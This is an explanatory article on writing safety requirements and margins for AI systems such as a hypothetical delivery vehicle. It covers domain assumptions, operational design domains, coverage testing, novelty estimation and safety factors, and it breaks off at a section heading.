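# Eliciting safety requirements for AI systems when the operating domain is poorly characterised

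## The problem of writing safety requirements for an unknown setting

A safety requirement for an AI system is a condition in the world that must hold for the system to count as acceptably safe. Designers usually have to write it early, while they know only part of the operating domain, meaning the places, weather, people and tasks that the system will meet. They cover the rest with a margin, some capability held in reserve. If the margin is too small, people are left at risk, and if it is larger than the real conditions require, the system is slower, more expensive or less useful, and the designers may never find out why. Elicitation, which means drawing out requirements and facts about the domain from people who know them, is one way to choose the right margin. The subject belongs to requirements engineering, the branch of software engineering concerned with what a system is for and what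 it relies on, and it borrows from much older work on margins in mechanical and civil design.

A hypothetical driverless vehicle delivers parcels in a town centre and has to stop for pedestrians. Its designers have measured the main streets but have not fully surveyed the side streets, some of which have cobbles, parked vans and a weekly market. Before launch, they must still state how far ahead the vehicle has to detect a person and how soon it has to brake. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, includes a similar example of a driverless vehicle that delivers supplies within a fixed business district.

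### Domain, specification and requirement

The usual way of setting out the problem comes from two software researchers, Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson. Zave recounts that basic issues, including the meaning of refining a requirement, puzzled them both when they began working together, and that their answers matured into a 1997 paper called "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering". The paper keeps apart some statements that engineers tend to run together. In the wording of University of Waterloo's *Terminology*, a course glossary taken from it, a requirement expresses what the customer wants from the project, and a domain assumption describes the world as it would be without the machine or in spite of it. A specification is something engineers can implement directly, and it supports the requirement. With D for the domain assumptions, S for the specification and R for the requirement,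 the relation between them is

D, S ⊨ R

If the domain assumptions D are true of the world and the machine satisfies its specification S, then the requirement R follows. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E where later authors write D, and requires that R be deducible from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything the vehicle's safety depends on must therefore appear in D or S, or the argument is incomplete.

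For the delivery vehicle, a first attempt might read:

- R: the vehicle stops before it reaches any pedestrian in its path.
- S: the vehicle reports every pedestrian in its camera's view, and commands full braking within a fixed time of the report.
- D: a pedestrian in the path comes into view while the vehicle still has room to stop, and the road gives at least as much grip as the main streets did when the designers measured them.

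R follows from D and S. When someone steps into the road, the camera has them in view early enough (by D), the vehicle reports them and brakes (by S), and the tyres grip (by D), so the vehicle stops short of them. On a cobbled lane covered in wet leaves, the same vehicle can report the person and brake on time but still slide into them. It satisfies S throughout, but R fails because the assumption in D about grip is false. The assumption about visibility can also be false, as when a person steps out from behind a parked van and comes into view too late. Engineers could test the software against S for years without finding either fault, because both are in D.

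*From Worlds to Machines*, by the requirements researcher Axel van Lamsweerde, discusses two cases in which a system's behaviour was derived correctly from assumptions that could fail in its setting. When an Airbus A320 got into serious trouble landing at Warsaw on a rainy day, the cause may have been an implicit assumption in its braking logic that the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving along the runway. A plane that aquaplanes on a wet runway can move without its wheels turning. The other case is a worked example of a car whose handbrake releases when the engine speeds up, on the assumption that this happens only when the driver presses the accelerator. Starting the air conditioning also speeds up the engine, so on a hot day the handbrake can release when nobody wants to drive off.

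Van Lamsweerde sorts assumptions by how far they can be relied on. Properties hold because of natural laws. Hypotheses describe the world but need not always hold, like the claim about grip in the lanes. Expectations concern what people will do, such as pedestrians looking before they cross, and the machine cannot enforce them. Jackson adds that D has to describe the world as it will be once the machine is running in it, and he singles out traffic patterns and human habits as notoriously hard to predict. For example, pedestrians who learn that the delivery vehicle always stops may step out in front of it more readily than they did in any survey.

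### The written domain and the margin

The operational design domain, or ODD, is the written description of the conditions a system's makers designed it for. SAE International's driving standard defines it as the operating conditions in which a particular driving system, or one feature of it, is designed to function. These can include limits on environment, geography and time of day, and features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. One of the standard's examples is a vehicle that operates only on a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. For the delivery vehicle, the ODD might be paved streets in the town centre, in daylight, without snow.

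The ODD is easily confused with the operating domain and with D. The operating domain is the town itself, including the leaves on its roads. The ODD is a text that specifies part of the town, and D is what the designers assume is true in that part. The leaf-covered lane at noon is inside the ODD because it is paved, central and in daylight, but the assumption about grip is false there.

Regulators have begun to require written descriptions of the operational design domain (ODD). According to Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the draft United Nations regulation on automated driving requires manufacturers to describe the ODD's geographic limits, road types and conditions, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. A UN vehicle-standards forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according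 to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A manufacturer could complete every heading in the draft and still not mention leaves.

The margin covers what the written requirements leave out or get wrong. *Margins in design* (Brahma, Ferguson and colleagues, 2023), a review of the engineering literature, defines it as the difference between what a design can do and the minimum it needs to function. If the vehicle detects pedestrians 30 metres ahead and never needs more than 20 metres to stop on the streets its designers have measured, its margin is 10 metres.

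*Design margins* (Eckert, Isaksson and Earl, 2019) splits such a margin into buffer, which deals with uncertainty, and excess, the overcapacity left after that. If the designers think an unsurveyed lane could lengthen the stop by up to 6 metres, then 6 of the 10 metres are buffer and 4 are excess. Suppose they then measure the lanes and find that the worst adds only 2 metres. The other 4 metres of buffer become excess, although the vehicle has not changed. The designers can use the excess for something else, such as a higher speed. If a rule still requires them to hold 6 metres in reserve, the margin is over-specified, meaning it is larger than the real operating domain and the agreed level of risk require. Over-specification is hard to notice largely because the physical margin is the same before and after the survey.

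### Why learned components make this harder

An engineer can write down half of the vehicle's specification. "Command full braking within a fixed time of a report" has the form Jackson prescribes, a rule about events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings. "Report every pedestrian" does not have that form, and is really a requirement that has been put in the specification. The camera shares only light with the street, which it records as pixel values, and somebody still has to state which patterns of pixels are pedestrians. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the same difficulty for cars, noting that it is unclear how one would specify that there is a car in an image.

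Engineers address the lack of a written specification by training a detector on labelled images, which then serve as the specification. The National Academies accept that such a specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect data for every possible combination of inputs. Between the examples, safety depends on an assumption of smoothness, roughly that an input between two training examples should get a response between theirs. This is difficult to ensure with some learning algorithms.

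The data also introduce unstated assumptions about the domain. Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae (2019), in *Engineering problems in machine learning systems*, explain that developers usually split one pool of data into a training set and a test set, so the two resemble each other. The developers either do not know how the pool relates to conditions in service or silently assume that it matches them. If the delivery vehicle's footage comes from the main streets in summer, its detector depends on pedestrians looking as they do in that footage. No document lists that assumption, and a good test score will not expose it because the test images have the same gap. Some dependences are stranger, such as that of a system mentioned by the National Academies, which relied on snow in the background to tell bears from dogs.

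This weakens the separation between the domain assumptions, D, and the specification, S. Jackson wanted specifications that programmers could satisfy without referring to the environment. But whether a learned detector reports a pedestrian depends on the light, the weather and what the person is wearing, so a false assumption about the street can change what the machine does as well as the effects of its actions. In *From Failure to Alignment*, Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) write this failure as D′, S ⊭ R, meaning that the system meets the requirement, R, under its nominal assumptions, D, but breaks it under some other admissible conditions, D′. In their framework, REAL, which they tried on a simulated braking system, they take such a failure as evidence that the assumptions are incomplete, that the requirement is vague or unrealistic, or that the specification does not deliver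 it. Developers can therefore make the repair in any of these three places, although changing the detector is the most obvious choice.

As a partial remedy, Kuwajima and colleagues propose specifying the test data in advance. In their illustration, 40% of the data come from fine days, 30% from fine nights, 20% from rainy days and 10% from rainy nights. Each condition can have its own target for how often the model confuses pedestrians with vehicles. Specifying the data this way makes the assumed mix of conditions visible, so someone who knows the area can dispute it. The method covers only the conditions that someone thought to specify.

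### What a margin can and cannot cover

Brahma and colleagues report a classification of uncertainty by Hastings and McManus that includes statistically characterised variables, known unknowns and unknown unknowns. In an operating domain, these are roughly measured variation, variation that designers know exists but have not measured, and conditions that nobody has listed.

Margins work well for known variation, such as rain on the main streets. The designers have measured wet and dry grip and can look up how often it rains, so they can decide how rare a case the vehicle must withstand and size the margin to fit.

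The designers know that the cobbled lanes are slippery, but nobody has measured how slippery. A margin can cover this too if someone can bound the uncertainty, but before the survey that bound is partly a guess. The 6 metres above were a guess. A cautious guess may well over-specify the margin, while a bold one may leave the vehicle too little road to stop.

A safety margin protects only against conditions that affect the quantity it is measured in, and an unforeseen condition may affect a different one. Brahma and colleagues cite a 1958 report by Lusser that describes a "factor of ignorance", as high as 10, which structural engineers use to allow for contingencies nobody knows about. This makes sense for a beam because many unforeseen loads reach it as stress, and a stronger beam resists stress whatever the cause. A vehicle's extra stopping distance similarly allows for a patch of spilt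 oil, because oil lengthens the stop. On market day, however, a trader in a padded vegetable costume may stand in the lane handing out leaflets, which nobody on the design team anticipated. The extra distance does not protect the trader if the detector never reports a person there.

No one can list every condition that a system may meet in an open setting. Jackson observes that a general statement about the physical world may have an unlimited number of exceptions, and the National Academies warn that systems in open settings will meet novel objects even inside the domain their makers planned for. These systems also can't reliably recognise novelty, since a neural network learns only the features required for its training task. Brahma and colleagues note that some authors think experience can turn such unknowns into measurable variables. This has worked, at least in part, in aviation. Shanley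 drew on the good service records of earlier aircraft for the 1.5 factor of safety he introduced when he revised the American airworthiness rules in the 1930s, but developers of the first delivery vehicle in a town have no such records to use.

### Four ways to proceed

The designers can learn more about the domain, for example by measuring the lanes and filming the side streets in winter. Brahma and colleagues point out that testing reduces uncertainty and so frees margin for other uses, as it did with the 4 metres. But surveys take time and mostly answer questions that somebody thought to ask.

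Restricting the domain is often quicker. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment*, guidance on assuring autonomous systems, advises that developers who cannot demonstrate sufficient safety within the defined conditions may need to restrict those conditions further. For example, a delivery vehicle that is kept out of cobbled side streets does not need to handle cobbles, but the people who live there get no deliveries from it. The vehicle must also detect when it is about to leave the permitted conditions, and it may have to rely on a learned component that also makes mistakes.

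Another option is to widen the safety margin, for example by requiring the vehicle to drive more slowly everywhere. This is attractive because it takes no new knowledge of the setting, but the vehicle must then drive on every street as slowly as the most dangerous lane requires.

The remaining option is to ask people who know the place. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a research survey, describes validating requirements as highly dependent on domain knowledge, and Jackson gives discussion with domain experts as one reason for writing assumptions down. A postal worker who has walked the lanes for ten years could tell the designers where the leaves collect and what happens on market day. Asking is probably the most direct way to learn about conditions that nobody on the design team has listed, but the designers have to find the right people, and those people have to mention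 things they may no longer notice.

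## Describing the operating domain and finding what the description omits

The designers have to put whatever the postal worker tells them into the vehicle's operational design domain (ODD), which starts as a list of attributes, such as rainfall or road surface, with a range of permitted values for each. They seldom have to write this list from scratch. Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang (2024), in *Comprehensive Multi-Environment Operational Design Domain Taxonomy for Intelligent Systems Safety Design*, merged the published schemes for road vehicles into a single table covering physical infrastructure, operational constraints, objects, connectivity, weather and zones. They report that two standards, the international ISO 34503 and the British PAS 1883, go further and specify how to define each element and make it measurable, so that "light rain", for example, becomes a figure that a sensor can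 check.

Some lines of the delivery vehicle's ODD might read as follows, with invented figures:

| Attribute | Permitted | Excluded | At the limit, the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rainfall | Up to 5 mm per hour | Heavier rain, snow | Slows at 4 mm per hour and parks at 5 |
| Road surface | Asphalt, paving, dry cobbles | Wet cobbles, gravel | Takes another street |
| Light | Sunrise to sunset | Night | Returns to the depot before sunset |
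| People | Adults and children, on foot or in wheelchairs | Dense crowds, such as the weekly market | Stops and calls a remote operator |

The last column is easy to neglect. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) sets out an eight-stage method for arguing that an autonomous system is safe, and one stage covers what happens outside the described domain, or operational domain model (for cars, usually the ODD). Sensors cannot recognise the domain's boundary perfectly, so a system may have to use a simpler, stricter one. A drone that can fly safely in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h might have a single working limit of 12 km/h. A car might use its wipers' switch to the rapid setting as a proxy for the rainfall limit, provided that the switch happens in lighter rain than the limit allows.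 These stricter limits exclude some conditions that the system could have handled, which gives the ODD its own margin.

The designers must also decide what the system does once it is outside its operating domain. Some systems can return by their own action, as a submersible that has sunk too deep can by rising, but a car cannot stop the rain that took it outside its domain. Handing control to a person is often slow. Hawkins and colleagues cite a case in which a driver took around 35 seconds to steady the car's steering.

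### Choosing the level of detail

An ODD can include the right attribute and still be too coarse. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose domain description lists walls and doors but not their materials. The materials matter for safety because some sensors, such as laser rangefinders, cannot detect a translucent door. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they want children and adults listed separately. They also warn that too much detail produces too many combinations to analyse, and they expect designers to revise the level of detail as later work reveals differences that matter.

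Ranges alone also miss the way attributes limit one another. The delivery vehicle may be safe at 15 miles per hour and safe on wet paving, but unsafe at 15 miles per hour on wet paving. Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, consider such relations almost impossible to define beforehand when they depend on something as complex as weather. They propose to derive the ODD from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition gets a function αᵢ that equals 1 at that point and falls towards 0 with distance from it. The functions combine into

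α(x) = 1 − ∏ᵢ (1 − αᵢ(x))

and a condition x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. The resulting region can have any shape, so it can follow a limit on speed that tightens as the road gets wetter. It exists only in the dimensions that somebody chose to record, however. If the vehicle's log has no column for leaves, a leafy lane and a clean one are the same point.

Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, use "novelty" for data that fall inside the ODD as written but would fall outside it if the ODD had one more attribute. They distinguish novelty from a wrong limit on an existing attribute. In their example, the ODD of a learned component for take-off allows speeds up to Mach 0.4, which heavy cargo aircraft often exceed during take-off. Either the designers excluded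 these aircraft deliberately, or they missed a requirement and will discover it in operation, after which the limit might rise to Mach 0.5. Nobody could tell which from the number alone, which is a good reason to record why each limit was chosen. A later engineer who mistakes an oversight for a deliberate exclusion will leave it in place.

### Counting the combinations

Even if the list of attributes were complete, there would be far too many combinations to test them all. An ODD with twenty attributes and four values for each has 4²⁰ combinations, or about 1.1 trillion. A simulator running a thousand of them every second would need about 35 years, and a twenty-first attribute with four values would raise that to 140 years. Designers therefore have to choose which combinations to test, and it is not obvious how. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate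 Edge Case Scenarios*, remark that SACE, which Alexander co-wrote, encourages simulation with scenario coverage but provides little guidance on how to do it.

Pairwise coverage is a common compromise. It requires every combination of values for any two attributes to appear in at least one test. Twenty attributes with four values each make 190 pairs of attributes, and each pair has 16 combinations of values, so there are 3,040 combinations to cover. This takes few tests because each test covers 190 combinations at once. At least 16 tests are necessary, since each test covers only one of the 16 combinations for any pair of attributes. At most 125 are needed, because a scenario picked at random contains any given combination with probability 1/16, so some scenario always contains at least a sixteenth of the combinations still missing. If the designers choose such a scenario each time, the number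 of missing combinations drops below one by the 125th test.

A pairwise suite will expose every problem that two listed conditions are enough to cause, but it may miss one that takes three. Suppose the delivery vehicle fails to stop only when cobbles, wet leaves and a downhill slope occur together. The suite might test leafy cobbles on the flat, dry cobbles on the slope and leafy asphalt on the slope, and the vehicle could pass all three tests. Twenty attributes have 72,960 three-way combinations of values. A suite of 50 tests can contain at most 57,000 of them, so it leaves out at least 15,960. If nobody listed leaves as a condition, neither a pairwise nor a three-way suite will include them.

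### Coverage in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants test data to cover the whole ODD of a learned component. In its guidance, EASA anticipates pairwise coverage, according to *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026). In an earlier study, *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) tried to make it practical to cover every relevant combination. They worked with VerticalCAS, a prototype that advises a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close.

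Five variables describe an encounter between two aircraft. The team divided the difference in altitude into 100 bins, each aircraft's vertical speed into 32, the time to closest approach into 60 and the previous advisory into 9, which makes 55,296,000 combinations. They then reduced the previous advisory and the other aircraft's vertical speed to one bin each, which left 192,000 combinations.

Next they removed combinations that could not lead to a collision. In their scenarios the other aircraft flies level, and the pilot's own aircraft climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute. With time τ left, a near collision is therefore possible only if the difference in altitude is at most

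h_max(τ) = min(1,500 ft, 100 ft + 3,200 ft/min × τ)

where 1,500 feet is the limit of the ODD and 100 feet is the separation that counts as a near collision. In ten seconds the aircraft can close about 533 feet, so with ten seconds left, any difference above about 633 feet drops out. The team also dropped encounters in which the two aircraft are already moving apart. This left 76,416 combinations to cover.

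The 1.97 million rows of data from earlier simulations covered only 2,001 of those combinations, or 2.62%. Nobody had designed the simulations for coverage, but the result shows that even a very large log can cover only a small part of a domain. Engineers can use the list of missing combinations to create new scenarios.

Choices about what to study account for much more of the reduction than physics does. Collapsing two variables removed 99.7% of the original combinations. Stefani and colleagues hold that their constraints discard nothing relevant to safety. For the altitude limit, this is right as long as the other aircraft flies level. If it climbs or descends, its vertical speed must be divided into bins again. Removing diverging encounters is more doubtful, because the network might send the pilot back towards the other aircraft, and a test should check whether it does. The team stresses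 that a bin counts as covered after a single scenario, whether or not the network gave the right advice.

Data can also fill a range in the wrong proportions. The later study by Stefani and colleagues compared the data with a target distribution for each variable. For altitude, the data filled 89.65% of the bins but clustered within 500 feet of level, while the target was a wide bell curve reaching to 2,800 feet on either side. They measured the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

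D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

in which P(x) is the share of cases that the target puts in bin x and Q(x) is the share in the data. It is zero when the two agree. The altitude data scored 1.04, where the team treat anything from 0.5 up as a failure. A second measure, Cramér's V, rated the same data as good, so the verdict depends partly on the choice of yardstick, and the thresholds for both are rules of thumb.

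The target itself is harder to establish. The study recommends deriving it from real-world data or, if those are unavailable, from simulation, then physical reasoning, and finally expert knowledge. In the case study, the team relied on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. Designers who face a poorly characterised domain will usually have to do the same. To check whether their data are representative, they need to know how often each condition occurs, which is much of what they are trying to find out.

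### Estimating how much nobody has seen

Coverage figures measure only the conditions that somebody has listed. ISO 21448, a road-vehicle standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but not well enough, sorts scenarios partly by whether engineers know of them. Hodge and colleagues explain that engineers verify the system against the known unsafe scenarios and then have to look for unknown ones. It would help to know how many unknown unsafe scenarios remain.

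A log of past events can give a rough answer, by a method named after I. J. Good and Alan Turing. Suppose that the delivery vehicle has logged 1,000 events and the designers have sorted them by type of condition. Thirty of the types occur exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next event is of a type never seen before is the number of types seen once, N₁, divided by the number of events, N:

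P(new type) ≈ N₁ / N = 30 / 1,000 = 3%

Of the 1,000 events in the log, 30 are of a type that appears only once, so each of those would have been a new type if it had come last. If the events are in random order, the next one should be a new type about 3% of the time. This estimate is uncertain, because a count of about 30 can easily differ by five or so from one log to another.

If the true chance that an event is of a new type is 3%, there is a 78% probability that the next 50 events include at least one.

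The method assumes that past and future events are independent draws from the same unchanging mix of conditions. Events in a town violate this assumption in several ways. Conditions change with the season, so an estimate from a log that runs from June to August applies to similar summer conditions, not to November. Events also cluster. One set of roadworks may produce ten entries in a morning, which makes a type of event the vehicle has met only once look familiar and makes the estimate too low.

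The estimate also depends on how the designers sort the events. If they count the trader in the vegetable costume as a "pedestrian", they record no new type of event, whereas finer categories would give more types that occur only once and so a higher estimate. The 3% covers harmless novelties as well as dangerous ones. It should fall as the designers see more of the town, so it can help them decide whether to keep surveying, but they can't use it to work out what they have missed or how large a margin would cover it.

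### Searching for failures with REAL

The designers can also look for missing conditions by trying to make the system fail. Bennaceur and colleagues designed their REAL framework around this search. In their simulated car, a learned detector called YOLOv5 looks for pedestrians and conventional code applies the brakes. A grammar defines the scenarios, and its top rule is

scenario ::= actor environment behaviour

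Other rules list what can fill each place, such as a child, fog or crossing from left to right. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar and favours those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes for no reason. Every scenario consists of named attributes, so an engineer can trace a failure back to a particular part of the domain description.

Some failures are uninformative, such as a crash in fog so thick that nobody intended the car to drive in it. REAL therefore separates valid failures, which happen under conditions within the ODD, from spurious ones, which come from unrealistic or out-of-scope scenarios. Bennaceur and colleagues counted failures in 50% fog as valid because a car could plausibly meet it, and took failures in extreme fog as a sign that they had not stated the limits of the domain clearly enough. The distinction is necessary, but a team can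 abuse it by narrowing the ODD afterwards to make almost any failure spurious. Narrowing the ODD fixes the problem only if the car then stays out of the excluded conditions.

The next step is obstacle analysis, which turns a collection of valid failures into a condition that explains them. If θ stands for the settings of a scenario, an obstacle O satisfies

D(θ), S ⊨ O and O ⇒ ¬R

In words, the scenario and the system together cause O, and O means the requirement is not met. The team grouped the failures by hand into three categories: small pedestrians, poor visual contrast and fog. The detector, which the team had trained on COCO, a general image collection, consistently failed to detect children confidently enough to trigger braking, although its detection of adults was comparatively stable. Fog made detection worse for both groups, though there were only five runs for each. The detector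 missed the children in every run and sometimes detected the adults late. A team could reasonably exclude thick fog from an ODD but could hardly exclude children, so the system itself had to be repaired to detect them.

Bennaceur and colleagues tried several, with these results:

| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| A larger detector | Average precision rose from 0.47 to 0.55, but each image took 7.22 ms instead of 5.62, and late braking persisted at short distances |
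| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of children | Collisions in the failing scenarios fell from 100% to 0% in nominal weather, and successful braking in 50% fog rose from 0% to 100% |
| Brief retraining on 50 examples of failures | Detection confidence rose by less than 5%, and the failures with children and fog remained |
| Graded braking, which starts at 30% confidence and becomes full above 85% | Collisions with children fell from 100% to 8% (2 of 25 runs) |

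They also rewrote the requirements to specify visibility limits, thresholds for delay and confidence, and the braking that the car guarantees when the detector's confidence is low.

Graded braking is the most interesting of these for anyone setting a margin. It makes the car respond to weaker evidence than before, and it needed no new data or retraining. It presumably causes more unnecessary braking, as an earlier change to the detector and its thresholds did, but the team give no count of unnecessary stops for graded braking. The 8% collision rate is also imprecise, because 2 collisions in 25 runs would be compatible with a true rate from about 1% to 26%, even if the runs were a random sample of the relevant conditions.

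Some of the improvement from fine-tuning may come from the detector adapting to simulated images, and that part would not carry over to a real street. The 1,000 examples came from a dataset made with the same simulator that the team used for testing, whereas COCO consists of photographs. In the first 25 runs, the original detector was unreliable with adults as well as with children. Bennaceur and colleagues attribute the larger detector's failure to its slower processing, but this is hard to accept as it stands, because at 30 miles per hour a car travels only about two centimetres in the extra 1.6 milliseconds.

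The study did not compare REAL with any other way of working, and the paper cautions against reading the results as the effect of the framework itself. Fine-tuning is a standard technique, and an engineer who noticed that the car was hitting children might well have tried it without a grammar or an obstacle model. REAL contributes a record that connects the failure, the assumption behind it and the repair. No real stakeholders took part, so the study did not test how they would judge which failures are acceptable, which usually comes up in workshops with them.

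The search also can't generate scenarios outside its grammar. Bennaceur and colleagues acknowledge that a dog running into the road would need new rules. Hodge and colleagues use one language model to propose scenarios and a second to criticise them, partly because such models have general knowledge of the world. That might add conditions an engineer would not have listed, but their scenarios specify obstacles, waypoints and goals as coordinates, and that format can't represent a vegetable costume.

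### The domain as the network has learned it

Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, think the problem is more basic than missing entries. People describe a domain in terms of roads, weather and road users, while a neural network processes arrays of numbers. The conditions in which it works well may therefore have boundaries that no human description matches. Engineers who plan all their tests around the human description will gain false confidence and miss hazards. Ryan and McDermid want engineers to examine the trained network, work out its actual domain and design safeguards for the gaps. They would add training only where a gap is serious and nothing else would deal with it better. They cite YOLOv5 labelling street art on a building as a bus, and the fatal 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, before which an automated car kept changing its classification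 of a pedestrian pushing a bicycle.

The REAL experiments support part of this. The simulated car hit children in nominal weather, where a human driver would expect no special difficulty. An ODD of "pedestrians, clear weather" would have included those children, so the detector's actual domain was narrower than the written one. Stefani and colleagues concede a related point in the April study of VerticalCAS: covering every combination of inputs does not guarantee coverage of a network's internal representation, in which very different inputs can end up close together.

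Ryan and McDermid also suspect that refining the human description further may take more effort than it is worth, but the evidence for this is weaker. Once someone thought to separate children from adults, the failures in REAL followed an ordinary human category, and engineers could act on it. "A person pushing a bicycle" is an ordinary category too. But REAL varied only attributes that its grammar named, so it could hardly have found a boundary that matches no human category. A fairer test would give one team time to refine the ODD and another the same time to probe the network, then count how many failures on unfamiliar streets each had predicted.

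Nobody has reported such a test in this work. Ryan and McDermid's position paper contains no experiments, and they say they are unsure how feasible their approach is. Someone would have to translate whatever the network responds to back into terms that apply to a street, and might have to repeat this after each round of training, because retraining can move the boundaries. The approach does not really conflict with SACE, which McDermid also co-wrote and which starts from a human description. The delivery vehicle's designers could analyse their detector and find that it misses people against brightly painted walls, but they would still need a description of the town to know whether it has such walls.

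## Rules for setting a safety margin under uncertainty

Once the designers have described the town as well as they can, they have to turn the description into numbers for the vehicle, such as a maximum speed. Take a street where parked vans limit reliable sight to 25 metres. A vehicle that travels at speed v, takes time t to react and then brakes at a constant rate a comes to a stop within

vt + v²/(2a)

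The vehicle covers the distance vt before the brakes act and the rest while they slow it down. If d is the distance it can reliably see, the highest speed at which it can stop in time is

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at

With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and 25 metres of sight, the results are:

| Assumed road | Braking | Maximum speed |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | 7 m/s² | 56 km/h |
| Wet | 5 m/s² | 49 km/h |
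| Ice | 2 m/s² | 33 km/h |

The vehicle is the same in every row, so the grip that the designers assume determines the speed. At 56 km/h on ice, the vehicle needs 68 metres to stop and would still be travelling at about 47 km/h when it reached a person 25 metres ahead. At 33 km/h on a dry road, it would stop in about 10 metres, 15 metres short of that person. The designers don't know how often each row will apply, but engineers have four main rules for choosing a speed without knowing this.

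### A fixed safety factor

The French engineer Bernard Forest de Bélidor apparently introduced the safety factor in 1729. The rule takes an expected demand on the system and a number k greater than 1, and requires

capability ≥ k × demand

For the vehicle, the capability is the distance it can see, 25 metres, and the demand is its stopping distance on a dry road. If the factor k is 1.5, the vehicle must be able to stop within 16.7 metres on a dry road, which limits it to 44 km/h. At that speed it needs 21 metres to stop on a wet road and 43 on ice. A factor of 1.5 is therefore enough for a wet road but not for ice, which would require about 2.4.

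The designers do not have to decide what the spare 8.3 metres are for, which is an advantage in a town that nobody has fully surveyed. At 44 km/h, the vehicle can still stop in time if its braking falls to 3.9 m/s², or if its reaction time rises to nearly 1.2 seconds, whatever the cause.

Choosing k is difficult. Engineers commonly use about 2 for the structural members of buildings, where they understand the loads well, and 3.5 to 4 for pressure vessels. Aircraft often get only 1.5 because they must be light, and their makers compensate with strict quality control and maintenance. These values come from long experience, which the delivery vehicle's designers lack. A factor of 1.5 also has no fixed relation to the chance of a collision, which depends on how often the road is worse than the factor allows. If the expected demand already includes a cautious allowance, the factor multiplies that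 allowance too, so the margins compound.

### A probabilistic target

A designer can instead state how often a failure is acceptable. This rule needs a probability distribution for the uncertain quantities and a target p, and it permits a speed only if

P(vt + v²/(2a) > d) ≤ p

Suppose the designers believe that 90% of emergency stops will happen on dry roads, 9.8% on wet roads and 0.2% on ice, and they will accept one failure in 1,000 stops. At 56 km/h the vehicle fails on both wet roads and ice, or 10% of the time. At 49 km/h it fails only on ice, but 0.2% is still twice the accepted rate, so the limit has to be 33 km/h. If the true share of icy stops were 0.05%, the vehicle could drive at 49 km/h.

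A difference of 3 stops in 2,000 thus changes the permitted speed by 16 km/h. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one stop in 1,000 happens on ice, the designers would need a log of about 3,000 stops, none of them on ice. A summer log would easily meet that requirement, but it would not show how often stops happen on ice in January.

The data become much harder to collect when the target is a rate of deaths. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) puts the chance of a fatal accident at about 10⁻⁶ per hour of human driving and suggests that society will want 10⁻⁹ from machines. It estimates that demonstrating this on the road would take around a billion hours, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour, and that any change to the planning software would mean starting again. Even a billion hours is too few for a confident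 claim, because a vehicle whose true rate is just above 10⁻⁹ would still have about a 37% chance of completing them without a fatal accident. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion hours without one.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at the driving-technology company Mobileye keep the 10⁻⁹ target for sensing errors but claim to need only about 10⁵ hours of recorded data to support it. Their design uses at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. If each of two subsystems makes a dangerous error about three times in 100,000 hours, and their errors are independent, the errors will coincide about once in a billion hours. But fog could degrade both subsystems at once, and then their error rates can no longer be multiplied. Independence is an assumption about the domain, and nobody can check it to one in a billion hours without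 collecting the data that the design was meant to make unnecessary.

### Safety factors against probabilistic design

Engineers and philosophers have argued over whether probabilities should replace safety factors. Niklas Möller and Sven Ove Hansson defend safety factors in *Principles of Engineering Safety* (2008). They class them as a form of safety reserve, one of their four broad approaches to safety, alongside inherently safe design, fail-safe design and procedural safeguards. In their view, these approaches protect against uncertainty, where the probabilities are unknown, as well as against calculable risks. An engineer who judges a reserve only by its effect on the calculated risk will therefore undervalue it.

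*Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?* (Doorn and Hansson, 2011) lists five things that a structural safety factor is supposed to compensate for: higher loads than expected, worse materials than expected, an imperfect theory of how the structure fails, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Engineers can often measure how loads and materials vary and give them probability distributions, but they can rarely do this for the other three. A calculated probability of failure usually leaves those out, so it is a mistake to read it as the true frequency of failure.

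However, probabilities are much better than safety factors for making comparisons. Suppose the designers' model attributes eight of every ten expected collisions to ice and two to slow detection, and they can work on only one. They should start with ice, and this would still be right if the real split were six to four. A safety factor of 1.5 doesn't help them choose, and they can't use it to work out how much safer a factor of 2 would be. Doorn and Hansson conclude that the two methods complement each other and that engineers should keep both.

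This seems right for the delivery vehicle. The designers can use probabilities for wet and dry grip on the main streets, where they have measurements, and add a factor to the stopping distance to cover anything else that may lengthen it. Neither the probabilities nor the factor will protect the trader in the vegetable costume, because the detector may never report the trader at all.

### Protection against every case in a set

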